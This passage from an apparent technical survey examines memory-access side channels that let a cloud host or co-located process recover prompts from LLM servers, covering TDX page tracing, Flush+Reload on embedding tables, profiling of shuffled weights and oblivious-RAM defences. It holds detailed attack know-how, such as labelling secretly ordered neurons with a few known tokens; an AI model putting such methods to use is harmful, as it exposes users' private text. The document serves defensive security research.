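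Yang and Liu tested a lower-overhead way to hide these token counts. Their system keeps the DNA sequence on the user's machine and sends encrypted work to servers that hold the experts. In each layer, the user's machine adds dummy tokens until every expert has as many as the busiest one, so the servers see one count per layer instead of eight. Without padding, the source organism's group could be identified from the counts, out of 16 groups, with 54.9% accuracy. Padding reduced the accuracy to 8.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing, and made the system 1.2 times slower.

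An LLM server could pad its prompts in the same way, although nobody appears to have tested whether that stops an attacker from recovering text. Padding would save no computation during decode for a single user. Each step processes one new token, so the busiest expert has one token, and padding the others to match means running every expert. The method therefore suits prompts and large batches.

*SecMoE* (2026) proposes a different way to save computation, for cryptographic inference between two parties. The protocol privately selects the weights of the expert it needs and runs only that expert, instead of running every expert and then selecting a result. A CVM could imitate this by scanning all the experts and using a mask to copy out the ones it needs. This would avoid most of the multiplications, but the CVM would still read every expert, and reading usually takes most of the time when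 the server generates one token after another.

Ding and colleagues also suggest running the chosen experts in random order. This could confuse an observer who relies on timing, but a host that knows which pages hold which expert does not need the order. Adding noise to the router's choices would change the model's output. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded choices with random ones, recovery became less accurate but remained possible.

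Experts of different sizes can also be identified without any record of addresses. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an experiment in which an observer used the way the processor powers its matrix unit up and down to tell which of two experts of unequal depth had run. The observer was always right when the depths differed by at least eight layers, and less reliable as the difference shrank. Running both experts every time would hide the difference, but padding the number of tokens would not.

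An operator with enough compute to run every expert might do better with a dense model of the same size. Both models read all their weights for every token, but the mixture-of-experts model discards most of what it computes.

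## Keeping the host from observing accesses

Shuffling the weights, using oblivious RAM and reading the same weights for every input all require the operator to change the model or the program that runs it. The alternative is to change the platform so that the host cannot see which memory the guest uses. A server could then skip inactive neurons, look up tokens in an ordinary table and run only the experts it needs without the host learning anything from the addresses.

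### The case for fixing the platform

A change to the platform would protect every program in a CVM, including those with leaks their developers don't know about. Leaks are hard to find, and an LLM server has at least four places to look for them. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten programs for running LLMs and recovered text from all of them through the embedding table when the model ran on the CPU. The ten included PowerInfer, the program that SparSEEty attacked.

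Vanoverloop, Sánchez and colleagues note in *TLBlur* (2025) that even cryptographers struggle to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. They also repeated Xu and colleagues' 2015 attack on a JPEG library and still recovered recognisable images from the unmodified library, even with the protection against interrupts that Intel now supplies for SGX.

However, the vendors exclude such leaks from their threat models, so Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe them on their project's website as a known limitation of TDX rather than a break of its encryption. The researchers notified Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025.

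Processor vendors have practical reasons for promising little protection against a host that observes memory accesses. The host has to manage memory, guests share caches because separate ones would waste capacity, and researchers keep finding new channels. Intel's attempts to stop single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the guest after every instruction, show that a stronger promise would be hard to keep. TDX originally checked for suspiciously short intervals between interrupts and, when it detected them, let the guest run a random number of instructions. Wilke and colleagues evaded this check by lowering the processor's clock speed. Intel switched to counting instructions, but Rauscher and colleagues then found that an attacker could predict the random numbers by running another guest on the same core. Their method takes about 3.7 milliseconds per step, and Intel has announced plans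 to fix the flaw.

None of this affects SparSEEty, because Jo and colleagues designed it to work without single-stepping.

### What TDX would have to change

TDX hides the page tables and ciphertexts of private memory from the host, but the host can still have pages blocked, which is enough to obtain a page-access trace.

Larger pages would show the host less detail about which memory the program accesses. TDX can map memory in pages of 2 MiB instead of 4 KiB, and a 2 MiB page holds 256 of Llama-2-7b's neurons. If the program uses half of the neurons for each token, it will almost always touch every page, so the host can't tell from the page accesses which neurons were used.

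The protection is weaker for other data. In OPT-6.7b, if neurons fired independently and at the average rate, the program would touch a given 2 MiB page for 97.8% of tokens. The 64 pages of one layer's down projection would then reveal about 10 bits per token. That is less than the 15.6 bits needed to identify a token, but the host could combine observations from several layers with the model's predictions. Seeing which 2 MiB page of Llama-2-7b's embedding table was read would narrow each token to 256 of 32,000 candidates. Each expert usually fills many such pages, so the host could still tell which experts ran.

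The guest cannot force the host to use large pages. Hornetz and colleagues point out that the TDX module lets the host split a 2 MiB page into 4 KiB pages and merge them again. An attacker can therefore watch large pages first to find the interesting region, then split only that region.

One proposal would let customers switch off the functions that block and split pages. The host uses these functions to swap memory or move a running guest to another machine, and many workloads need neither. A narrower version would let the guest mark certain pages as immutable, so the host could not change their mapping or permissions until the guest shut down.

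This restriction would suit an LLM server well, because the server loads the weights once and never moves them, and the customer has usually paid for a fixed amount of memory. The provider could no longer move the running server during maintenance and would have to restart it elsewhere, which means loading about 13 GB again for Llama-2-7b. The customer would also need attestation to confirm that the restriction was on, because otherwise the host could leave it off. Since the TDX module is software, Intel might be able to offer the restriction without a new processor, although Hornetz and colleagues did not build or test it.

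Immutable pages would not stop the host from observing accesses through the caches. The host cannot read a guest's private memory, but it can time a failed attempt to learn whether the guest has recently used that cache line. This works because the cache cannot hold two versions of the same physical address under different encryption keys, so one evicts the other. Hornetz and colleagues suggest including the key's identifier in each cache line's tag, which would let both versions coexist. Alternatively, the processor could make every such read by the host look like a cache miss, or reject it.

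Either change would need new hardware, and neither would stop every cache attack. In Prime+Probe, an older method, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks which of it has been evicted. This works even if cache lines are labelled, because guest and host still compete for the same space. To watch a hundred neurons, a host would need to follow only one cache line in each neuron's column. Jo and colleagues suggest that cache attacks could reveal neuron activity but did not try one, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work without page faults to separate the tokens.

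Customers who rent today's machines need protection before these changes are available. The attack by Hornetz and colleagues worked on all three generations of Intel server processors they tested, up to Granite Rapids.

### Defences developed for enclaves

Researchers have worked on the same problem in SGX for about ten years, trying either to keep sensitive pages where the operating system cannot disturb them or to make the page activity it observes uninformative.

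TLBlur does the latter and runs on existing SGX processors. It relies on the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small processor cache of recent address translations. While a page's translation is in the TLB, the processor does not consult the page tables to access that page, so the operating system cannot observe the access. Each interruption empties the TLB, so an attacker keeps interrupting the enclave.

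Recent SGX processors can run a handler inside the enclave whenever it resumes after an interruption. Vanoverloop and colleagues use this to refill the TLB before the program continues. Their compiler adds code that records which pages the program uses, and the handler reloads the translations for the $N$ most recently used pages.

A decryption routine might process a secret key one bit at a time, with its main loop on page A, its squaring function on page B and its multiplication function on page C. The program accesses pages A, B, A, C, A for a 1 and A, B, A for a 0, so an ordinary page-access trace reveals the whole key. With $N \ge 3$, the operating system sees only the first use of each page, however long the key is. For the JPEG library, $N = 30$ was enough to hide everything except the number of blocks in the image.

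The extra code made programs take 2.24 times as long to run on average. Vanoverloop and colleagues estimated the total at 2.80 times the original running time, assuming the handler adds another 25%. They also compared TLBlur with earlier defences, several of which appear below, but the overheads come from different programs and are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Method | Extra running time reported for SGX | Use in a CVM holding gigabytes of weights |
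|---|---|---|---|
| Autarky | Hides the addresses of page faults and makes the operating system cooperate with the enclave to move pages | 18% to 25% | Suitable in principle, but needs new hardware; immutable pages would have a similar effect |
| SGXL | Uses 2 MiB pages | Negligible | TDX already has such pages, but the host can split them |
| Heisenberg | Reloads sensitive pages' translations after each interruption | 300% to 3,000% | The TLB is too small for the weights at 4 KiB per page |
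| TLBlur | Reloads recently used pages' translations after each interruption | 28% to 504% | Same limit, and a CVM gets no notice of interruptions |
| Pigeonhole | Copies code and data that depend on secrets into one staging area | 29% to 400,000% | The program would have to copy inactive columns too, which gives up sparsity |
| Klotski | Applies oblivious RAM to pages | 25% to 1,022% | Possible, but every access costs more |

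The TLB's limited size is the main obstacle to using TLBlur for an LLM. On the processor that Vanoverloop and colleagues used, the TLB holds 2,048 translations for 4 KiB pages, but a single layer's down projection in Llama-2-7b takes up 22,016 such pages. TLBlur would hide repeated use of the most active neurons, but a rarely active neuron's pages would usually no longer be among the recent ones, so the host would still see it fire.

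The handler would also take too long. It has to sort its record of pages without leaking the result, which took about 250,000 processor cycles for a program with 8,192 pages. The time grows in proportion to the number of pages, so Llama-2-7b, with over three million, would need nearly 100 million cycles per interruption. Vanoverloop and colleagues assumed one interruption per million cycles of useful work. At that rate, the server would spend almost all its time in the handler. Their prototype also doesn't support multiple threads or vector instructions, and fast inference on a CPU depends on both.

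A design made for LLMs could avoid some of these problems. In 2 MiB pages, the same down projection needs only 43 translations, and a handler could reload all of them every time without keeping a record. This would work only if the guest could detect when the host had interrupted it and the host could not split the pages. TDX guarantees neither in the versions these researchers examined. Vanoverloop and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal, TDExit-Notify, that would give TDX guests the same notice of interruptions as SGX enclaves. AMD would need a firmware update to provide this notice. Cache attacks would remain possible in either case.

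### Detecting an attack

If the platform cannot stop the host from observing the guest's memory accesses, the guest might still be able to detect it. Early SGX defences looked for unusually frequent interruptions. Déjà Vu increased running time by 1% to 4%, but T-SGX increased it by 10% to 90% and needed a processor feature that Intel has since deprecated. Vanoverloop and colleagues consider such detectors fragile because they raise false alarms and miss some attacks. An attacker who reads page tables, for example, may not need to interrupt the program at all.

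Hornetz and colleagues suggest a detector for CVMs. TDX can give a guest its own performance counters, which count events such as cache misses. A monitor inside the guest would record normal counts and raise an alarm when later counts differed from them. The host could not switch off the monitor without stopping the guest.

Slowdown alone is a poor sign that the host is observing accesses. SparSEEty slows the server by only a few per cent, about as much as TDX itself slows an ordinary virtual machine. During the attack on the tokeniser, tokenising a prompt took 62 milliseconds on average for Llama 3.2 and 346 for Gemma 3, which a user would barely notice.

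The stops might be easier to detect than the lost time. Before the host can block a page again, every core running the guest has to exit it and clear its cached address translations, which should cause extra TLB misses in the guest. But a server that reads millions of 4 KiB pages for every token already has many misses, so a detector would probably do better to look for a pattern, such as disturbances at the same point in every token's computation. Hornetz and colleagues do not report testing their detector against their own attack.

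A detector would also need to work quickly, because the host might already have the prompt by the time there was enough evidence to confirm an attack. Refusing to answer at that point would protect only the rest of the conversation. A malicious host could also trigger false alarms by scheduling the guest badly, until the operator raised the threshold or turned the detector off. Detection may be more useful as a deterrent, since a provider that depends on its customers' trust has reason to fear any evidence of spying.

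### An unprivileged process on the same machine

An unprivileged process cannot block another program's pages, so the proposed changes to page management are not relevant to it. It can still observe accesses through the cache if it shares memory with the LLM server, and programs often share the model itself. When two programs map the same file, the operating system keeps one copy in the page cache and gives both programs access to it.

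Gao and colleagues used this to attack models running on ordinary PCs. A spy program opens the model file for reading and uses a technique called Flush+Reload. It repeatedly removes rows of the embedding table from the processor's cache, then times how long they take to read again. If a row reads quickly, the victim must have used it in the meantime, which reveals a token. The spy program has to know the file's format to locate the rows, but it sends the victim no prompts.

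The measurements missed some tokens, included false ones, and captured the prompt's tokens out of order because the server processes them in parallel. The researchers trained language models to repair the text. On average, the reconstructions were 94.8% similar to the answers and 82.7% similar to the prompts, measured by the number of characters that would have to change. Accuracy fell for longer prompts, to 32.2% in the worst case. Using a GPU helped protect only one of the ten programs, Hugging Face's Transformers, which looked up embeddings on the GPU while the other nine did so on the CPU.

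Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, carried out a similar attack on a server that ran the model on a GPU. They found that large models quickly push embedding rows out of the cache, so a spy that watches too many tokens misses some of them. From a single run they recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text, but 80% to 90% of an API key, because a key uses far fewer different tokens. An attacker who knows what kind of secret to expect can therefore recover much more of it than of ordinary text.

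One of the three remedies Gao and colleagues discuss is for the server to load a private copy of the model instead of mapping the shared file. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more instances ran at once. The operator also has to turn off page merging, which combines identical pages in memory and could make the private copies shared again.

They prefer access control, which lets only designated programs share the model's memory. The operating system would check a program's identity before letting it map the file. Trusted programs would still save memory by sharing, but Gao and colleagues found that current software for local LLMs lacks this control. On a dedicated server, ordinary file permissions could provide much of the same protection if the LLM service ran under its own user account.

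The third remedy is to divide the cache so that the spy and the server use separate parts. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology can do this on Xeon server processors but is typically unavailable on consumer ones, where people mostly run local models. Adiletta and Sunar warn that both cache partitioning and a ban on shared pages often reduce performance too much or are too difficult to deploy.

A CVM prevents this kind of sharing with other virtual machines, because each guest's private memory has its own key and the host cannot merge encrypted pages. Programs inside the same CVM can still share the file, and shuffling and encryption at rest do not protect against them. A program with permission to read the file gets the decrypted contents from the operating system, and if the model is public, it can recover the secret order by matching the file's columns to the public weights. An operator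 who shuffles the weights must therefore also restrict access to the file inside the guest.

The page cache can reveal memory accesses to an attacker who does not measure the processor's cache. In *Page Cache Attacks* (2019), Gruss and colleagues used operating-system functions, such as mincore on Linux, that report which pages of a file are in memory. An attacker who forces a page out of memory and later finds it there again knows that some program has used it. This works in units of 4 KiB, which is fine enough to pick out one neuron of Llama-2-7b. Linux developers responded by letting mincore report on a file only to processes that own it or may write to it. An operator can also lock the model's pages in memory so that an attacker cannot force them out.

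Protecting the model file does not protect everything the server reads. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that targets the step that turns the answer's tokens back into text and needs no shared model data. Private copies of the weights and access control on the file would not stop it. Gao and colleagues expect that attacks on the embedding table could also work without shared memory, but would be harder because many rows of the table would compete for the same part of the cache, and the attacker would first have to learn which ones.

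### Observing the memory bus

Someone with physical access can bypass page management by reading addresses off the memory bus. Jo and colleagues did not try this, but they cite a 2026 paper in which Chuang and colleagues broke Intel's confidential-computing systems with a device placed on a DDR5 memory bus, the type found in current servers.

Reads served from the processor's caches don't appear on the memory bus, but caches would hide little in a large model. Between one token and the next, Llama-2-7b reads more than 5 GB of up-projection and gating weights alone, far more than a cache holds, so the cache will have evicted most of the down-projection columns read for the previous token. An attacker who also controls the host knows which physical memory the host gave to each guest page and can match the addresses on the bus to neurons.

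Immutable pages would not affect this attacker. Notice of interruptions would not help either, because the guest never stops, and dividing the cache between programs does not change what travels over the bus. Oblivious RAM and reading the same weights for every input would still protect the text, because they change the addresses that the program requests. A secret layout would hide which neuron each address belonged to, as long as the attacker could not learn the layout by profiling.

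## Does a fixed secret layout withstand profiling?

Static randomisation keeps the same secret order of neurons from one request to the next. Its effectiveness depends largely on whether the attacker can get known text into the model. Jo and colleagues, who suggest the shuffle, assume that the host cannot send prompts. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, assume that the attacker can, and conclude that randomising a table's layout makes an attack harder without removing the leak. However, they attacked a lookup table, and Jo and colleagues did not test their shuffle, so applying this conclusion to shuffled neurons is an inference.

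### Labelling four pages with two tokens

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each on its own page, and the operator has arranged them across pages A to D in a secret order. The attacker has a copy of the public model and an account with the service. They run their copy on two tokens, "tea" and "coal". Neuron 1 fires for both, neuron 2 only for "tea", neuron 3 only for "coal", and neuron 4 for neither. The attacker then sends both tokens to the service and records which pages the program accesses.

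| Page | Touched for "tea" | Touched for "coal" | Neuron with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 3 |
| B | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| C | No | No | 4 |
| D | Yes | No | 2 |

The attacker now knows the shuffled order. If another user's token touches pages A and D, the attacker can tell that neurons 2 and 3 fired and search the vocabulary for a matching token, as if the operator had never shuffled the file.

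An attacker without the weights can identify tokens without knowing which neuron is on which page. They run their own prompts and record which pages each token touches. If "tea" touches pages B and D and "coal" touches A and B, then someone else's token that touches A and B is probably "coal". Shuffling the neurons into a fixed secret layout makes no difference to this attack.

The dictionary is less reliable than the labels because a neuron's activity also depends on the preceding text, and nobody can try every word after every possible text. This dependence matters least in the first layer, which is the layer Jo and colleagues watched.

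### Why the number of orders is no protection

Four pages can be arranged in 24 orders, and two tokens were enough to find the right one. Profiling lets the attacker identify each page separately, and every token provides evidence about all of them. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess the whole order at once, even though the 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama-2-7b have about $2^{132{,}000}$ possible orders. Similarly, a lock with ten dials has ten billion settings, but a thief would need at most 100 tries if each dial clicked at the right digit.

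One token gives a yes or no for each of the 11,008 pages or page groups, so 12 tokens could in principle carry the 132,000 bits needed. In practice, the attacker needs enough tokens for every neuron to have a different pattern. If neurons fired independently for half of all tokens, the probability that any two still had the same pattern after $T$ tokens would be at most

$$\binom{11{,}008}{2}\cdot 2^{-T}$$

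This is about 6% for 30 tokens and 0.006% for 40. A prompt of two or three sentences could be enough.

Sparser models take longer to profile. At OPT-6.7b's average firing rate of 1.48%, two independent neurons differ on only 2.9% of tokens, and the attacker would need about 800 tokens to bring the same bound below 1%. Real neurons are not independent, and some pairs that usually fire together will take longer to separate. Confusing such a pair does the attack little harm, because both neurons reveal nearly the same information. The attacker also needs only about a hundred neurons, and in a sparse model the most informative ones fire more often than average, which makes them quicker to label.

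The attacker's predictions don't have to be perfect either. Suppose private fine-tuning makes the public copy mispredict a neuron on 10% of tokens. Over 200 tokens, accesses to the right page would differ from the predictions about 20 times. If each neuron fired on half of the tokens, independently of the others, accesses to a wrong page would differ about 100 times, typically give or take 7.

The host must watch every page in a layer to label the whole layer, which slows the server considerably. If the server handles one user at a time, the host can do this during its own requests, when no customer is waiting. Afterwards it can watch only the hundred pages it needs.

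### Profiling a table with an unknown layout

Hornetz and colleagues used prompts to calibrate their attack on the tokeniser in a TDX guest. The tokeniser's hash map sorts pieces of text into buckets, each with a linked list of entries. To look up a piece, the program follows the list in that piece's bucket until it finds the piece or reaches the end. If the host knows where each entry is, the entries the program visits reveal which piece it looked up.

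The host first works out the map's layout in virtual memory from the program file. It then sends specially written prompts and traces the guest's accesses to find the same entries in guest-physical memory. It needs the model's vocabulary but not the weights. According to Hornetz and colleagues, the host needs to do this only once, because the layout typically stays the same until the process restarts. After that, a single trace was enough to recover a prompt with more than 90% similarity on average.

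In that attack, the host did not know the physical layout, but the operator had not tried to hide it. Weiss and colleagues came closer to testing a secret shuffle. They attacked the tables that two widely used libraries use to turn the answer's tokens back into text. llama.cpp stores its table in token order. Hugging Face's library uses a hash map with a random seed, so the entries can be in different places each time the process starts, but they stay there until it ends.

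The attacker was an unprivileged process sharing a processor core with the victim. It timed accesses to the 64 sets of the core's first-level cache, which revealed much less than page faults would. Thousands of tokens share those sets, and a classifier given a single measurement identified the right token less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn sequences of groups into text. They learned the groups by profiling the running process with known text.

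The table gives results for general conversation. Each figure is the share of answers for which the attack's reconstruction of the first 32 tokens had the same meaning as the original, as judged by another language model.

| Model and machine | llama.cpp, in token order | Hugging Face, random seed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, laptop | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, desktop | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3, laptop | 39.7% | 25.5% |
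| Llama-3, desktop | 44.5% | 43.0% |

The attack did worse against the random seed in three of the four comparisons, but it still worked in all four. The libraries differ in other ways, so the seed may not explain the gaps. An attacker who profiles each process separately does not need to know its seed.

On the laptop with llama.cpp and Phi-3-mini, profiling with 250 prompts took about six minutes. It gave a success rate of just over 55%, compared with 57.5% for unlimited profiling. Each prompt was a request to repeat ten chosen tokens five times. An operator might notice such odd requests, so Weiss and colleagues also profiled with ordinary conversation. About 7,650 of these prompts over roughly three hours gave a success rate of about 53%.

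For most of these results, Weiss and colleagues matched recorded measurements to existing texts. They also ran the whole attack on a live system, the AI agent program OpenClaw, using Phi-3-mini through llama.cpp. The success rate was 30.1%, about half the rate for the same model and library on the desktop. They attribute the drop to irregular timing and imperfect alignment. A host that stops the guest at each page access would largely avoid both problems.

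### From tables to neurons

These attacks mainly depend on the same input leading to the same memory locations, which also holds for shuffled weights as long as the layout lasts. Neurons may even be easier to label than table entries, because every token provides evidence about every neuron in a layer, while an entry stays unidentified until its token or piece of text comes up. The 250 prompts covered at most 2,500 tokens, under 8% of Phi-3-mini's vocabulary, and Weiss and colleagues had to choose the most common ones. Once attackers have labelled the neurons, they can use the public weights to calculate the pattern for tokens they have never sent.

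Weights are harder to profile than table entries for two reasons. First, a table entry belongs to one token or piece of text, whereas a neuron fires for many tokens and its activity depends on context. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the effect of context, but one who has only queries must estimate it from examples. Second, Hornetz and colleagues could learn part of the tokeniser's layout from the program file, but the program contains no record of the operator's shuffle, so the attacker has to find the whole order by observation.

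A host with the public weights and query access would therefore very probably recover a fixed order of neurons, perhaps from a few prompts. It is less clear how well a host could profile a model whose weights it did not have.

### Profiling without sending prompts

A host that cannot send prompts may still know some of the text the model processes. Chat software usually wraps each prompt in a standard template, and many services put a fixed system prompt in front of it. A host that knows this text, perhaps because it comes with open-source software, can use it as if it had sent the prompt itself. In the idealised model with half the neurons active, 40 known tokens would be enough to label a layer. A server can cache its results for a fixed opening and reuse them across requests, but it still has to process that text at least once after starting.

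If the host knew none of the text, it would have to rely on statistics. Some neurons fire much more often than others, so the host can count how often the program accesses each page and compare these counts with the public model's firing rates on similar text.

Firing rates alone would probably not identify most neurons. If the rates in a layer of Llama-2-7b were spread evenly between 0% and 50%, the host could use a million independent tokens to estimate the rate of a neuron near 25% to within about 0.09 percentage points, but about 38 neurons would fall within that range. The user's text may also differ from the host's comparison text, and collecting more text would not correct the resulting error.

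The host can narrow the choice by checking which neurons fire together. In the four-neuron example, suppose neurons 2 and 3 each fire for 30% of tokens, but neuron 2 often fires with neuron 1 and neuron 3 rarely does. If the host has already identified neuron 1 from its unusually high firing rate, it can tell the other two apart. A real layer has over 60 million pairs to compare, and each newly identified page helps to identify others.

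Jia, Wong and Khandelwal (2025) showed in *Found in Translation* how much an attacker can learn from correlations between page accesses. The attack, FIT, trains a small language model to translate a sequence of pages into the sequence of items the program fetched. The attacker cannot change the user's input but knows what kind to expect. The attacker creates training examples by running or simulating their own copy of the application.

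In one test, Jia and colleagues put patients' symptoms into a standard template, ran the prompts through a compressed version of BLOOM-560M, a small LLM, and recorded accesses to the embedding table. After training on 500,000 sequences, FIT correctly predicted every token in 91% of the 50,000 test sequences. Recording the accesses increased the time per request by only about 1%.

This was an easy case because the prompts used only 754 different tokens, and 95.9% of page accesses in the training data were to pages holding just one of them. A simple method that ignored the order of accesses got 93% of the tokens right. According to slides by Jia and colleagues, FIT averaged 99.9% accuracy on the medical LLM but 71.7% in a harder test on a recommendation model, where many more items shared a page.

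FIT is given the mapping of items to pages, so these results don't show whether it could undo a secret shuffle. Jia and colleagues also tested IHOP, an earlier attack on encrypted search, which is more relevant because it has to infer that mapping from statistics. IHOP compares how often one page follows another with how often one item follows another, then looks for the mapping that fits best. A passive host would face much the same problem with shuffled neurons.

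IHOP failed on the medical LLM, getting 94% of tokens wrong in the median prompt. Jia and colleagues had expected it to benefit from the pages that held only one relevant token, and suggest that its settings or search method may explain the failure. When they gave every item in the recommendation model its own page, IHOP did much better, correctly identifying all the items it was tested on in a significant share of requests. However, they had excluded the 12 largest of the model's 26 tables because IHOP could not handle them.

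These results leave the threat to shuffled weights uncertain. At 16 bits per weight, every neuron in Llama-2-7b has at least one page to itself, which should help a statistical attack. Each token also touches thousands of neurons' pages in a layer, giving the host far more to compare than a single table lookup would. But matching a whole layer would take a lot of computation. IHOP needed six hours for a search application with 10,000 items, close to the 11,008 neurons in one layer, and still failed on most of the application's accesses.

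The host also needs to observe enough text under one layout. A user who processed 10,000 tokens a day in a dedicated CVM would take 100 days to reach a million. Restarting the server with a new layout before then would force the host to begin again.

### How often to change the order

The easiest time to change the order is when the server starts. The operator can prepare several shuffled, encrypted copies of the model on a trusted machine and load a different one at each start. For Llama-2-7b, each copy takes about 13 GB of disk space. The operator should not reuse a copy, because a host that had labelled the copy's neurons could store the labels with the disk sectors they came from.

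Randomising the weight layout again at each start-up helps against a host that needs months of statistics, but not against one that can profile the server in minutes. Weiss and colleagues similarly say that restarting the process limits the time for profiling, but that the attacker can profile the new instance too.

Changing the order every hour would have a similar weakness. The host could even record a user's page accesses before sending its own prompts, then decode the recording if the order had not changed in between. To prevent this, the operator would have to change the order between every user request and every attacker prompt. A public service cannot tell which prompts come from an attacker, so it would need a new order for each request.

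A new column order for each request would stop the host from using one request to decode another, but known text within a request would still be a problem. If the host recognised the first 40 tokens as part of a template, it might use them to label the pages and decode the rest. Preventing this completely would require changing the order before every token, so that the program never read the same column twice in one order.

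Frequent layout changes are also difficult to hide. If the guest copied the columns one at a time, the host could track each copy and apply its old labels to the new pages. The guest therefore needs an oblivious sort, as square-root ORAM does when it rebuilds its array.

One such method is the bitonic sort, which always compares the same positions. With four blocks, each given a random tag, it makes three passes:

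| Pass | Positions compared | Tags afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 7, 2, 9, 4 |
| 1 | 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 2, 7, 9, 4 |
| 2 | 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 2, 4, 9, 7 |
| 3 | 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 2, 4, 7, 9 |

In the first pass, the program puts the first pair in ascending order and the second in descending order. In later passes, it puts every pair in ascending order. It reads and rewrites both blocks in each pair, even when it doesn't swap them, and uses masks instead of branches to choose between them, so the host sees the same accesses whatever the tags are.

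A layer of OPT-6.7b has 16,384 columns of 8 KiB each, or 128 MiB. Since $16{,}384 = 2^{14}$, the number of passes is

$$\frac{14 \times 15}{2} = 105$$

Each pass reads and writes all of the layer's columns, so the sort reads about 13 GiB and writes the same amount. At 100 GB per second, this would take about 0.28 seconds per layer, or nine seconds for the model's 32 layers. The rows of the up projection would have to follow the same new order, which doubles the work. A server could probably do this once an hour, but not for every token.

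The guest could reduce the memory traffic by doing several passes of the sort on each part of the data while that part is in the processor's cache. If 16 MiB fitted in the cache, the sort would need 10 trips through memory instead of 105. It would still read 1.25 GiB and write another 1.25 GiB, a total of 20 times the data needed to read every column once. Shuffling before every token would therefore be slower than giving up sparsity.

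Less frequent shuffling could use less memory traffic than reading every neuron's weights. In OPT-6.7b, skipping inactive neurons saves about 126 MiB of reads per token in each layer. Without the cache improvement, sorting the down projection takes as much memory traffic as this saves over 213 tokens, or about 427 tokens if the up projection is also sorted. Waiting that long between shuffles would give a host with known text time to label many of the most active neurons. Even with the extra traffic for shuffling, the defence would still depend on the attacker having too little text.

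### Shuffling to prevent theft

*CloakLM* also rearranges weights, but to make a model harder to steal from GPU memory. It considers attackers on neighbouring virtual machines, other GPUs and the physical connection to the GPU, who may obtain raw bytes without knowing how the program has arranged them. Ordinary AI software stores weights in long, continuous stretches, which makes the arrangement easy to work out.

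CloakLM limits the bandwidth available for copying data, shuffles weights within and between layers, and scatters their pages across physical memory. The program still uses an ordinary range of virtual addresses. *CloakLM* reports near-normal speed in tests with LLaMA and Qwen models.

A thief needs the weights and enough information to reassemble them. Someone spying on prompts may already have a copy of the weights and only needs to learn which ones the program reads. Reordering the neurons within a layer would barely hinder a thief who obtained the whole layer, because the shuffled version computes the same output, so CloakLM has to break up the model on a larger scale. Scattering pages does not protect prompts if each page holds the same weights long enough for an attacker to learn what reads of that page reveal.

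*CloakLM* describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and excludes attackers who control the serving machine's operating system or hypervisor. It acknowledges that an attacker who can read the page mappings could defeat any defence that hides the layout with software alone. Its results therefore do not show that remapping would protect a CVM from its host.

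## What oblivious access costs in LLM inference

Profiling can defeat a fixed secret layout but not oblivious RAM, so the main objection to oblivious RAM is its overhead. This depends mostly on what share of the data the program needs at once. A tokeniser looks up one entry at a time in tables of several hundred thousand entries, whereas a sparse feed-forward layer may need hundreds or thousands of its neurons for a single token. Researchers have measured the overhead for tokenisers but disagree about whether it is acceptable. For feed-forward weights, there seem to be only calculated estimates and no measurements.

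### Two verdicts on an oblivious tokeniser

Hornetz and colleagues tested an oblivious tokeniser as a defence against their own attack. It made lookups 53 to 369 times slower, but they called the overhead acceptable. In a preprint of June 2026, Lee and colleagues call the defence impractical because of this slowdown, and wrongly attribute that judgement to Hornetz and colleagues.

Hornetz and colleagues stored the vocabulary of Llama 3.2, more than 128,000 tokens, in an oblivious map, a table that hides which entry the program looks up. They timed only the lookups, comparing them with the ordinary C++ hash map on one core of a desktop processor, using 100,000 tokens sampled from Wikipedia text. The oblivious map was slower by a larger factor when it reserved less space for each token's text, because the program then needed more lookups and merges. Even the slow lookups took only microseconds,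 though, and for short prompts the model itself takes much longer.

A tokeniser makes many lookups for each token it produces. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, splits a word into characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a table of merge rules. Lee and colleagues give the example of "BPE" with a space in front. The tokeniser looks up the four characters, then checks the pairs space+B, B+P and P+E. The rule for space+B has the highest priority, so the tokeniser joins those two and checks the new pairs. It then joins P and E, and stops when no rule applies. Llama 3.1's tokeniser makes 15.5 lookups per token on average, and Gemma 3's makes 20.2.

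Llama 3.1 needs about 17.7 lookups per word. If one oblivious lookup takes 5 microseconds, the lookups for a 20-word question would take less than 2 milliseconds, which is too short to notice. A 100,000-word document would need about 1.8 million lookups, which would take nearly 9 seconds.

The effect of slow lookups also depends on how fast the model processes the prompt. On the NVIDIA H100 GPU that Lee and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B processes about 25,000 prompt tokens per second, or one every 40 microseconds. At 5 microseconds per lookup, tokenisation would take 78 microseconds per token, and the GPU would be idle much of the time. Hornetz and colleagues ran the model on the CPU, which takes far longer per token. An oblivious map could therefore be acceptable for short prompts on a CPU but impractical for long prompts on a fast GPU.

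Lee and colleagues also timed whole tokenisers, using Llama 3.1's tables:

| Design | Tokenisation time, compared with an unprotected tokeniser |
|---|---|
| Circuit ORAM (a tree ORAM) | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM, including rebuilds | 114.1 times |
| Square-root ORAM, excluding rebuilds | 3.6 times |
| Tokenising on the GPU, whose memory accesses the host cannot see | 631.7 times |

The GPU is so slow at this because each merge determines which pairs the tokeniser must check next, leaving little to do in parallel.

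With the tree ORAM, the time to first token (TTFT) was 3.1 times as long on average and 5.1 times as long in the worst case. These ratios are much smaller than 19.3 because tokenisation normally takes only 3% to 10% of the TTFT. If tokenisation takes 7% and becomes 19.3 times slower, the TTFT becomes about 2.3 times as long. The increase is larger for models that process prompts quickly.

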